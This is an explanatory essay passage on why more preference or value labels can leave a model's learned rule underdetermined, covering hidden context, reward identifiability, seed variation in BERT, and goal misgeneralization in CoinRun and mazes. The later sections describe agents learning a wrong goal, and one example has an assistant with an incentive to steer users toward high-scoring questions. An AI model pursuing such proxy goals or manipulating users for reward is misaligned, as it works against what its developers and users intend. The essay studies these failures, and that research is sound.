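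More labels measure a disagreement more precisely but don't resolve it. Suppose 60% of people think it is fine to cross an empty street on red and 40% think it is wrong. A million labels will confirm that split, and a model that has to answer yes or no will fit them best if it gives the majority's answer. The labels don't settle whether the majority should decide. Training on majority labels can also hide the split from developers. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref's majority labels were about as decisive on pairs where annotators' preferences diverged as on pairs with high agreement.

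### What one score does with divided opinion

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, commonly the labeller's identity. They work out what the standard method of fitting a reward model does with unlimited comparisons when the data has hidden context.

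The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score *s* and predicts that a labeller will choose answer A over answer B with probability

*P*(A over B) = e^*s*(A) / (e^*s*(A) + e^*s*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model takes four steps:

1. Start with a provisional score for every answer.
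2. For each labelled pair, turn the difference between the scores into a probability.
3. Take minus the logarithm of the probability of the choice that the labeller made. This is the loss, which is large when the model was confident and wrong.
4. Adjust the scores until the average loss stops falling.

At the end of step 4, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the loss. If every pair appears equally often, an answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. The fitted scores then rank the answers by their average share of wins, known as the Borda count after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

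Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less. In an illustrative version with three replies and invented utilities, well-off students supply 80% of the labels and low-income students 20%, and each student chooses the reply with the higher utility.

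| Reply | Utility to well-off students | Utility to low-income students | Average utility | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay advice | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 40% |
| Pell Grants | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

Essay advice always beats campus visits and wins 80% of its comparisons with the grants, for an average win rate of 90%. With unlimited labels, the fitted scores settle at about 2.6 for essay advice, 0.7 for campus visits and 0 for the grants. The data completely determines these scores, yet the grants come last even though they have the highest average utility.

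Now suppose the information about grants is worth only 4 to low-income students instead of 20. They still rank it first, so every label stays the same, but the information's average utility falls to 1.6 and essay advice becomes the best reply. No number of these comparisons can show which situation is real. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that turns such choices into scores will, in some cases, produce a different ranking from average utility, even with unlimited choices.

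The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer to a hedged one and a hedged one to a refusal, while the other 40% prefer hedged to refusal and refusal to blunt. The hedged answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the blunt one and all of its comparisons with the refusal, so its Borda count is 70%. The blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its count is 60%. If the developer leaves out refusals, the blunt answer has the higher count. Two developers could therefore collect unlimited labels from the same people and train their models towards different answers.

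Some hidden context does no harm. The fitted ranking matches average utility if the deviations from the average are independent, have the same distribution for every answer and are reasonably well-behaved. Random misjudgements may come close to meeting these conditions, but the college example doesn't, because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about essay advice. Average utility also isn't obviously the right target, because it gives a lot of weight to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues say this could be quite dangerous.

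Richer labels can recover some of the missing information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that developers need comparisons among three answers when labellers differ in unobserved ways. Comparisons between two answers can fail to distinguish different populations of labellers. If half the labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50, just as it does if all six possible rankings are equally common. Rankings of all three answers would distinguish these two populations. They would not help with the college example, because the low-income students rank the replies in the same order whether the grants are worth 4 or 20 to them.

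### The constant that cancels

Suppose now that all labellers share the same values and make only the kind of random mistakes that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Unlimited comparisons still leave something open. Labellers normally compare two answers to the same prompt *x*, so the fit depends only on the difference between their scores. If someone adds any amount *C*(*x*) to the score of every answer to that prompt, the difference stays the same:

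[*s*(*x*, A) + *C*(*x*)] − [*s*(*x*, B) + *C*(*x*)] = *s*(*x*, A) − *s*(*x*, B)

Adding the same constant to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted probabilities or the loss. For example, one model might score refusing a dangerous request at 2 and complying at 0. For a harmless question, it might score a full answer at 1 and a curt one at 0. A second model might give the same scores for the dangerous request but 101 and 100 for the harmless question. Both models fit every comparison between responses to the same prompt equally well. The constant can be different for each prompt, so labels on a million new prompts leave a million new constants undetermined.

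This is harmless when a developer uses the scores only to choose between answers to the same prompt. But a filter that blocks every answer scoring below 1.5 would block the full answer under the first model and allow even the curt one under the second. An assistant that could influence what users ask next would also have an incentive under the second model to steer them toward harmless questions, where any answer scores at least 100. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would close this gap, which comes from the kind of label rather than the number of labels.

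### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The same problem arises when people demonstrate or compare whole sequences of actions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. A reward function here assigns a number of points to each step an agent takes. Data from a given source cannot distinguish two reward functions if the source would produce the same data under both.

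| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
| --- | --- |
| The full behaviour of a perfect agent | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every situation |
| The full behaviour of an agent that makes costly mistakes less often | Shaping, and redistribution across outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only changes to steps that can never happen |
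| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Some kinds of shaping, and changes to steps that no episode can reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | At least rescaling, and in some environments any change that keeps zero fixed and preserves the order of the steps |

Shaping means giving the agent points for entering a situation and taking them away when it leaves. If a delivery robot gains five points whenever it enters a warehouse and loses five whenever it leaves, every trip that starts and ends outside has the same total as it would without shaping, as long as later points count as much as earlier ones. Redistribution moves points between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same.

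Skalse and colleagues say that uncertainty about the reward function is not a problem when all the remaining reward functions lead to the same result in the intended use. If a developer only wants the best behaviour in the same environment that produced the data, most of the data sources are good enough. For instance, every reward function that explains a perfect agent's full behaviour makes the same behaviour best.

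Noiseless comparisons are an exception, because different reward values can fit them equally well however many are collected. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is better on average, and if it is worth 9, the safe option is better. In both cases, a labeller who always picks the better outcome ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so the labels can't be used to determine whether the agent should gamble.

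Labellers' mistakes can help us learn whether the win outweighs the loss. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with one point of score for every ten points of reward. They choose the safe option over the loss 73.1% of the time. They choose the win over the safe option 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71.1% if it is worth 9. With enough labels, we can tell from these frequencies whether the win outweighs the loss. But this works only if people err at the rates in the formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not carry the same information.

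Demonstrations can also mislead a developer when the environment changes. Suppose a treatment cures half of patients and injures the other half. One reward function gives 10 points for a cure and −10 for an injury, and another gives −10 for a cure and 10 for an injury. Both give the treatment an average of 0, so they predict the same decisions about when to use it. If a new version cures 90% of patients and injures the rest, the average becomes 8 under the first function and −8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances of an action's outcomes change, for any average value, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that value after the change.

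The theorem proves that such reward functions exist, but not that training would find them. It also requires that rewards can vary with the outcome of an action. Labellers would settle this example by comparing a cure with an injury directly. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities whenever each rules out something the other can't. However, most of the sources they studied have similar gaps in a single environment, and data from several environments may help more.

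### What the labels are evidence of

Every method so far assumes some link between people's values and their labels. Knox and colleagues tested two such assumptions for labellers who compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with more reward. The alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best available.

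The two assumptions often lead to different conclusions. Suppose a car in one clip is speeding toward a wall but hasn't hit it, while a car in another clip scrapes a wall as it escapes a crash. The scrape loses points, so the usual model ranks the clip heading for a crash higher, while the regret model ranks the escape higher.

The choice of preference model also affects what unlimited data can settle. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step raises the totals of equal-length clips by the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same preferences between them. But the agent now gains a point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. The regret model would predict different preferences, because walking toward the goal would become a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences always identify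 a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The proof assumes that labellers can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is less plausible in fields they know little about.

Labels can provide some evidence about which assumption is right. Knox and colleagues collected online workers' preferences about a simulated delivery task, and the regret model predicted those preferences better and led to better-aligned behaviour. But Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely correct. For example, standard models usually ignore people's attitudes to risk and how they discount the future. So it matters how much model error a method can tolerate before it infers the wrong values.

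Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot avoid the choice by learning people's values and imperfections together from the same data. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. A developer can observe only the actions, and for any reward function, some planner produces exactly those actions.

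Suppose someone says they want to lose weight but eats a second slice of cake every evening. They may value the cake and act sensibly, or value their health and lack self-control. They may also hate cake and consistently choose what they least want. All three accounts predict another slice tomorrow. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily rule out any of them, because each account can include a planner, a rule for turning values into actions, that fits whatever the person does.

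The natural reply is that the last account is absurd and that a learner should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Any pair that explains the behaviour also contains a description of it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
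2. Some useless pairs add almost nothing to that description. One says that the person values nothing and simply acts this way. Another says that the person values doing exactly what they do.
3. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, which probably takes a good deal of extra information.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.

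The third step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments, such as differences between cultures in what people regard as rational. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is very short. But the fourth step doesn't rely on the third, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

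Value labels have this problem too. Labellers report their judgments, but giving a label is also an action, and a learner still has to infer the values behind it. A labeller who rewards confidence even in wrong answers may value confidence, or may value truth and mistake confidence for a sign of it. Both accounts fit all of the labels but recommend different answers. If the labeller chose differently after seeing the correct answers, most people would conclude that they had valued truth all along. That conclusion assumes that informed judgments reveal someone's values better than uninformed ones do.

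Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative because observation alone can't supply them. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share many of them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that enough data could settle the rest once a few of these assumptions are built in.

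## Models that tie on held-out data and split on stress tests

Researchers have trained the same network repeatedly on the same data and compared the resulting models on unusual cases to check whether training arrives at the same rule every time. If it does, a developer has little reason to worry about the other rules that fit the labels.

### When two cues go together

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the labellers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from several fields. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart were smelling the paint. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. It did much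 worse on scans from other hospitals.

A toy dataset of stars and moons shows how a shortcut produces a tie. In every training picture, stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Stars also cover more pixels. A network can therefore sort the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels or by location. All three rules score equally well on an ordinary held-out test, because its pictures follow the same pattern. The fully connected network that Geirhos and colleagues trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once location no longer predicted the shape. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns in every part of a picture, would not have taken this shortcut, so which rule a network learns from this data depends on its design.

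Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcuts don't disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of ordinary photographs will mostly contain more cows on grass. Harm and norm-breaking go together in the same way in labels about theft and assault.

### Data that favours the wrong cue, and data that favours neither

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a network with good held-out accuracy might fail elsewhere. One is that the wrong cue improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, doctors draw in ink on the skin around lesions they judge cancerous, and their judgment may rest on information missing from the picture. The most accurate network for such pictures has to use the ink, so it will do worse on patients no doctor has examined. This is a structural failure, which all well-trained networks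 should share.

When the training data underspecifies the task, the right cue and the wrong cue predict the training labels equally well, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the network uses. Networks that differ only in their random seed may then fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

Both problems can arise with the harm and norm rules. The first arises when labellers mark harmless norm breaches "wrong" out of habit, and the second when the data contains no harmless breaches.

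D'Amour and colleagues give a simple example of such a tie from epidemic forecasting. In the standard model, an infection spreads at a rate β and each patient stays infectious for *D* days. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/*D*, so the first weeks of data determine this difference but not β or *D* separately. Suppose cases grow at 0.2 per day:

| β | *D* | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
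| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 5% |

Both settings fit the early data, but one predicts a peak about six times as high as the other. In the paper's simulation, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of *D*. Counts from nearer the peak would help, as would a separate study of how long patients stay infectious, but more precise counts from the first weeks would hardly help.

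To find out whether a training procedure has this problem, D'Amour and colleagues use the following protocol:

1. Train the same model many times, changing only the seed or a similarly minor detail.
2. Check that all the models have nearly the same held-out accuracy.
3. Run each model on stress tests, which use cases chosen to reveal which rule it has learned.
4. Compare the spread of results on the stress tests with the spread on held-out data.

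A stress test can compare subgroups, draw cases from a new source, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. If all the models do equally badly, the cause may be structural. If their scores vary widely and held-out accuracy doesn't predict the differences, that is evidence of underspecification. Because the models come from near-identical training runs, the spread in their scores is only a lower bound on how much models that fit the data equally well can differ.

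### One hundred runs of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of general text. In 100 separate runs, they trained it further on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples.

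A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. By this rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The HANS stress test includes many pairs on which this rule and similar ones fail.

| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, held-out pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
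| HANS, word rule gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| HANS, extra phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the swapped sentences, the worst model wrongly labeled every pair an implication and the best got 66% right, so the two disagreed on about 66% of the pairs. Even the best model did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

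The models agreed much more on MNLI itself, where two of them gave the same label to 93% of sentence pairs on average. But on 28% of the pairs, some models were right and others were wrong, so ambiguity across the 100 runs was at least 28%.

On the passive sentences, by contrast, nearly every model made the same mistake, concluding from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. Changing the seed made almost no difference, so either the data or the pretrained model that all the runs started from must have led them to this mistake. McCoy and colleagues found fairly consistent results on five of the six main categories in HANS. Results varied widely only in the sixth, which contains the swapped sentences, the extra phrases and the passives.

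Later work suggests that the models that did well on this category had learned a different kind of rule. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that models using syntax and models using word overlap lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that blending the weights of two models from different basins gives a model that fits worse than either.

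### Gender stereotypes at equal accuracy

The seed can also affect how much a model relies on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models were about equally good, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings.

The stress test used triples such as "a woman is walking", "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". For each profession, the researchers took the similarity between the profession's sentence and the woman's, then subtracted the similarity between the profession's sentence and the man's. A model that ignores gender should give a difference of about zero. The correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession in the United States was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others.

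They found a similar spread in models that work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the random seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model.

Accuracy was only weakly correlated with reliance on gender, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. This suggests that developers could choose a model with weaker stereotypes without losing much accuracy, but they would have to test for stereotypes directly. Models with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar results, especially on pronouns, so a developer who varies only the fine-tuning of one published copy will see only part of the variation between models.

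Neither task uses value labels, but many developers would care whether their model assumes that doctors are men. In these experiments, the tasks' own labels and the held-out tests provided almost no information about that.

### Larger models and the role of luck

D'Amour and colleagues also compared two image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained ResNet-50, a common network, 50 times from scratch. The other network, BiT, was larger. Its developers had pretrained it on about 300 million pictures, and D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it 30 times. The stress tests used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and artificially damaged copies of ImageNet pictures.

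| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ImageNet (standard deviation) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy on pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy on pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Average disagreement between two models, ImageNet pictures of ObjectNet's classes | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Average disagreement between two models, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

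Pairs of BiT models disagreed on ObjectNet half as often as pairs of ResNet-50 models, which is good evidence that scale can help off-distribution. But disagreement fell proportionally more on ordinary pictures, so the ratio of disagreement on ObjectNet to disagreement on ordinary pictures rose from about 2.1 to 2.7. On pictures with altered contrast, accuracy varied more among BiT models than among ResNet-50 models. The comparison also favors BiT, because all 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained network, while each ResNet-50 started from its own random weights. It doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger network.

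Some of the spread between models' test scores is luck, because any test has a limited number of questions. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and split the test pictures into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. Almost all of the variation in test scores came from which pictures were in the test. Jordan estimates that accuracy over the whole distribution of pictures varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points.

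The same correction can remove chance variation from stress-test results. In 1,000 ImageNet runs, the corrected standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The models therefore do differ on sketches, but only slightly. About one pair of models in every 50 runs would differ by more than a point, while the BERT models differed by 66 points on swapped sentences. These figures compare only accuracy, so they can understate how often the models disagree.

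Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. After the correction, accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Fine-tuning the larger BERT is known to be unstable, and other researchers have suggested ways to make it more stable, so this result doesn't mean larger models generally vary more. But it is a reason not to assume that making a model larger removes the spread.

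The larger BERT has 340 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Pretraining a current model several times would be very expensive, and we can't tell from these older results how much the resulting models would differ. Seed experiments on reward models are closer to current practice, and they mainly repeat the later stages of training.

### Rules that changing the seed does not find

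If every seed produces the same behaviour, the data may still allow other rules. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for these by forcing models to differ. They trained several models together and added two penalties to the usual objective:

1. One penalty applies when the same small changes to a picture would affect the outputs of two models. It pushes the models to rely on different features.
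2. The other applies when a model is sensitive to changes that don't occur in natural pictures. Without it, the models mostly became sensitive to different isolated pixels.

One experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture perfectly predicted the label. Each of the four stress tests randomized three of the pictures, so only the remaining one still predicted the label.

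| Picture that still predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight models forced to differ | Training on the test conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Networks trained the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit, which is the easiest picture to classify. Two such networks would agree on almost all inputs, including collages with a random digit, where both would be right only half the time. They would agree because ordinary training favors easy cues, so their agreement would not be evidence that the labels required the digit.

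Some of the alternatives do not tie, however. Even a network trained on data where only the vehicle is informative is right just 68.6% of the time, so a model that used the vehicle alone would score far below one that used the digit. It would not be in the Rashomon set with a tolerance of a few points. The house number comes closer, at about 92%, but a strict tolerance would also exclude a model that used it alone.

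Teney and colleagues also used Camelyon17, a dataset in which a model has to recognise tumours in tissue samples from hospitals outside its training data. Its creators had trained a network with ten random seeds and found that accuracy at the new hospitals varied widely. Teney and colleagues took one of these networks and retrained only its final classifier. With ordinary training, every seed gave about 68% accuracy at the new hospitals. When they forced the classifiers to differ, some did better and others worse, and the best reached about 82%. Accuracy at the original hospitals did not predict which classifiers would do well at the new ones.

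The researchers used labels from the test hospitals to pick the best classifier, so a developer without such labels could not count on reaching 82%. But a few labels would be enough, because accuracy on 1% of the test data, fewer than 1,000 pictures, had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the rest. A developer with many models that fit the existing labels may therefore benefit more from a small sample of the new cases than from a large addition to the old ones.

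Models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In an experiment on questions about photographs, three models were asked whether a man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses. All three wrongly answered yes, but each had focused on a different part of the picture.

### When agreement carries over to new cases

All of these experiments looked for disagreement. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found a much more orderly pattern in hundreds of image classifiers with different designs. For many changes in the data, how often two networks agreed on ordinary cases predicted how often they agreed on cases from the changed data.

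They converted each percentage into the matching position on a bell curve, a transformation called the probit, and plotted agreement on new cases against agreement on ordinary ones. On six of the eight changes in their main comparison, the points lay close to a straight line:

probit(agreement on new cases) = *a* × probit(agreement on ordinary cases) + *b*

For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, *a* was 0.87 and *b* was −0.239. This gives the following predictions:

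| Agreement on ordinary pictures | Predicted agreement in fog |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 81% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 99% | 96% |

If more training data makes networks agree more on ordinary pictures, and this line still holds, they should also agree more on foggy ones. This is probably the best reason to expect more data of the same kind to help off-distribution. It is an inference from Baek and colleagues' results, since they did not vary the amount of data on its own.

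Accuracy followed almost the same line as agreement. Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they can use the line to estimate a network's accuracy on new, unlabelled cases. On most of the datasets where the pattern held, these estimates were off by less than about two percentage points on average.

The line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement for fog, snow, satellite photographs and three datasets that other researchers collected to reproduce the originals. It explained only 23% for Camelyon17 tissue samples and 42% for camera-trap photographs of wildlife. Accuracy didn't follow a clear line on those two datasets either. Baek and colleagues don't claim the pattern is universal.

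Fog makes a picture harder to read, but an animal's shape still indicates what it is. Moving to a new hospital can make a previously useful cue useless. For value labels, spelling mistakes in a story about theft are probably more like fog, while a harmless norm breach is more like a new hospital, because it separates cues that used to go together. The BERT results on HANS don't fit a line of this kind either. The models' MNLI accuracies were within about one point of each other, so any line would predict nearly the same accuracy for all of them on swapped sentences, but their actual accuracies ranged from 0% to 66%.

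*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when data combines label noise with many irrelevant features, models that do better on the training distribution can do worse elsewhere. The result is about accuracy rather than agreement between models, but value labels are often noisy, so developers shouldn't assume that better accuracy on ordinary cases will bring better accuracy on new ones.

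### Better accuracy and shared errors

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) examines how multiplicity depends on a model's size and accuracy. The researchers trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical images, including blood cells, X-rays and breast ultrasounds. They trained the networks in groups of 50, varying only the starting weights of the last layer within each group. Statistical tests distinguished only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment from the best network in their group. Even so, the share of patients who received conflicting predictions ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

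They then compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a similar one of 19.5 million.

| Images | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of patients with the same prediction from all 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points |
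| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points |

The larger network's 50 versions agreed on more patients where it was clearly more accurate, and agreement barely changed where accuracy barely changed. This is encouraging, because a more flexible network could have found more ways to fit the data. It also fits the general rule that more accurate models can disagree on fewer cases. If more value labels raise accuracy, they will probably reduce multiplicity on ordinary cases. But Lockfisch and colleagues used ordinary test sets rather than stress tests, and they varied network size rather than the amount of data.

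On the chest X-rays, the overall share of patients with a unanimous prediction hardly changed when the researchers switched to the larger network, but about 5% of patients either gained or lost one.

All 50 models gave some patients the same wrong diagnosis. Ambiguity on these cases is zero, so a developer who looks only for disagreement will miss them, and sending disputed cases to a doctor would not catch them. Similarly, comparing 100 versions of BERT would not reveal the errors on passive sentences without correct labels. With the larger network, the models disagreed on some of the cases they had all gotten wrong, which made those errors detectable. On the abdominal CT and retinal scans, the share of errors common to all 50 models also fell.

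## When diverse data separates candidate concepts, and when it does not

More varied data narrows the set of rules that fit it only if it includes cases where those rules give different answers. A developer could collect a million stories about theft in offices, monasteries and space stations, in forty languages, and each might still describe an act that harms someone, breaks a norm and draws disapproval. A rule based on harm, one based on norms and one based on disapproval would then all fit every story.

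Suppose the harm rule is right and the developer has 10,000 correctly labelled cases on which the three rules agree. The table shows how often each rule would be wrong after the developer adds various other cases. Harmless breaches are cases like crossing an empty street on red in a town where nobody minds, and accepted harms are cases like opening the rival bakery.

| Cases added to the first 10,000 | Harm rule's error | Norm rule's error | Disapproval rule's error |
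| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000 ordinary cases | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 harmless breaches | 0% | 1.96% | 0% |
| 100 harmless breaches and 100 accepted harms | 0% | 1.96% | 0.98% |
| 100,000 ordinary cases and 200 harmless breaches | 0% | 0.18% | 0% |

The 200 breaches count against the norm rule, but only the accepted harms count against the disapproval rule.

Adding ordinary cases can even undo some of the narrowing. At a tolerance of 1%, the 200 breaches exclude the norm rule from the Rashomon set, but another 100,000 ordinary cases bring it back in, although it is still wrong on every breach. A developer can avoid this by measuring error on the separating cases alone, or by giving them more weight in training.

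These cases can separate the two rules even when many labels are wrong. If labellers get 40% of the 200 breaches wrong at random, the harm rule will match about 120 labels and the norm rule about 80. The chance that the norm rule matches at least as many as the harm rule is well under 1%.

Teney and colleagues use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to perform as desired. They argue that simply scaling up data and models won't supply the missing information.

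### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with different layouts but always put the coin at the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward on every level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The varied layouts had taught them to play well, but not which of the two goals to pursue.

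Success rates can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins at the far right still got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a baseline that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in about 55.5%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly on 0% to 20% of the training levels. Moving the coin on just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ran to the end, and moving it on more levels helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an earlier post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), describes the same experiment. One reader of the post estimated from its plot that moving the coin on 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third.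 The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin was moved on more levels, so the extra variety may have had a downside.

Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to collect coins everywhere. In a maze task, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

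Levels with a moved coin also fail to separate some pairs of goals. An agent would run past the coin whether its goal was "go right" or "go to the end wall". To separate these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different wrong goals, and the difference showed only in this new kind of level.

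### How rare separating cases can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a condition under which there are too few separating cases. Let α be the share of training levels on which pursuing the wrong goal can cost reward, and let ε be how far a policy may fall short of the best average reward and still count as good enough. If rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1 and

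α ≤ ε

then some policy that pursues the wrong goal is good enough. Such a policy can match the best one on all the other levels and lose at most 1 on a share α of levels, so its average loss is at most α. The norm rule in the table above survives for the same reason when its error is 0.18% and the tolerance is 1%.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether it does in three maze games, with between 0.001% and 10% of training levels separating the two goals. In two of the games, agents pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10%. In the third, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on, about 1% was enough. CoinRun's 2% falls between these figures, though Langosco and colleagues tested no share between zero and 2%. The thresholds differ by a factor of ten among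 fairly similar games, so they are a poor guide to how many separating cases a set of value labels needs.

A developer can make better use of rare separating cases by training on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this without telling the training method which levels they were:

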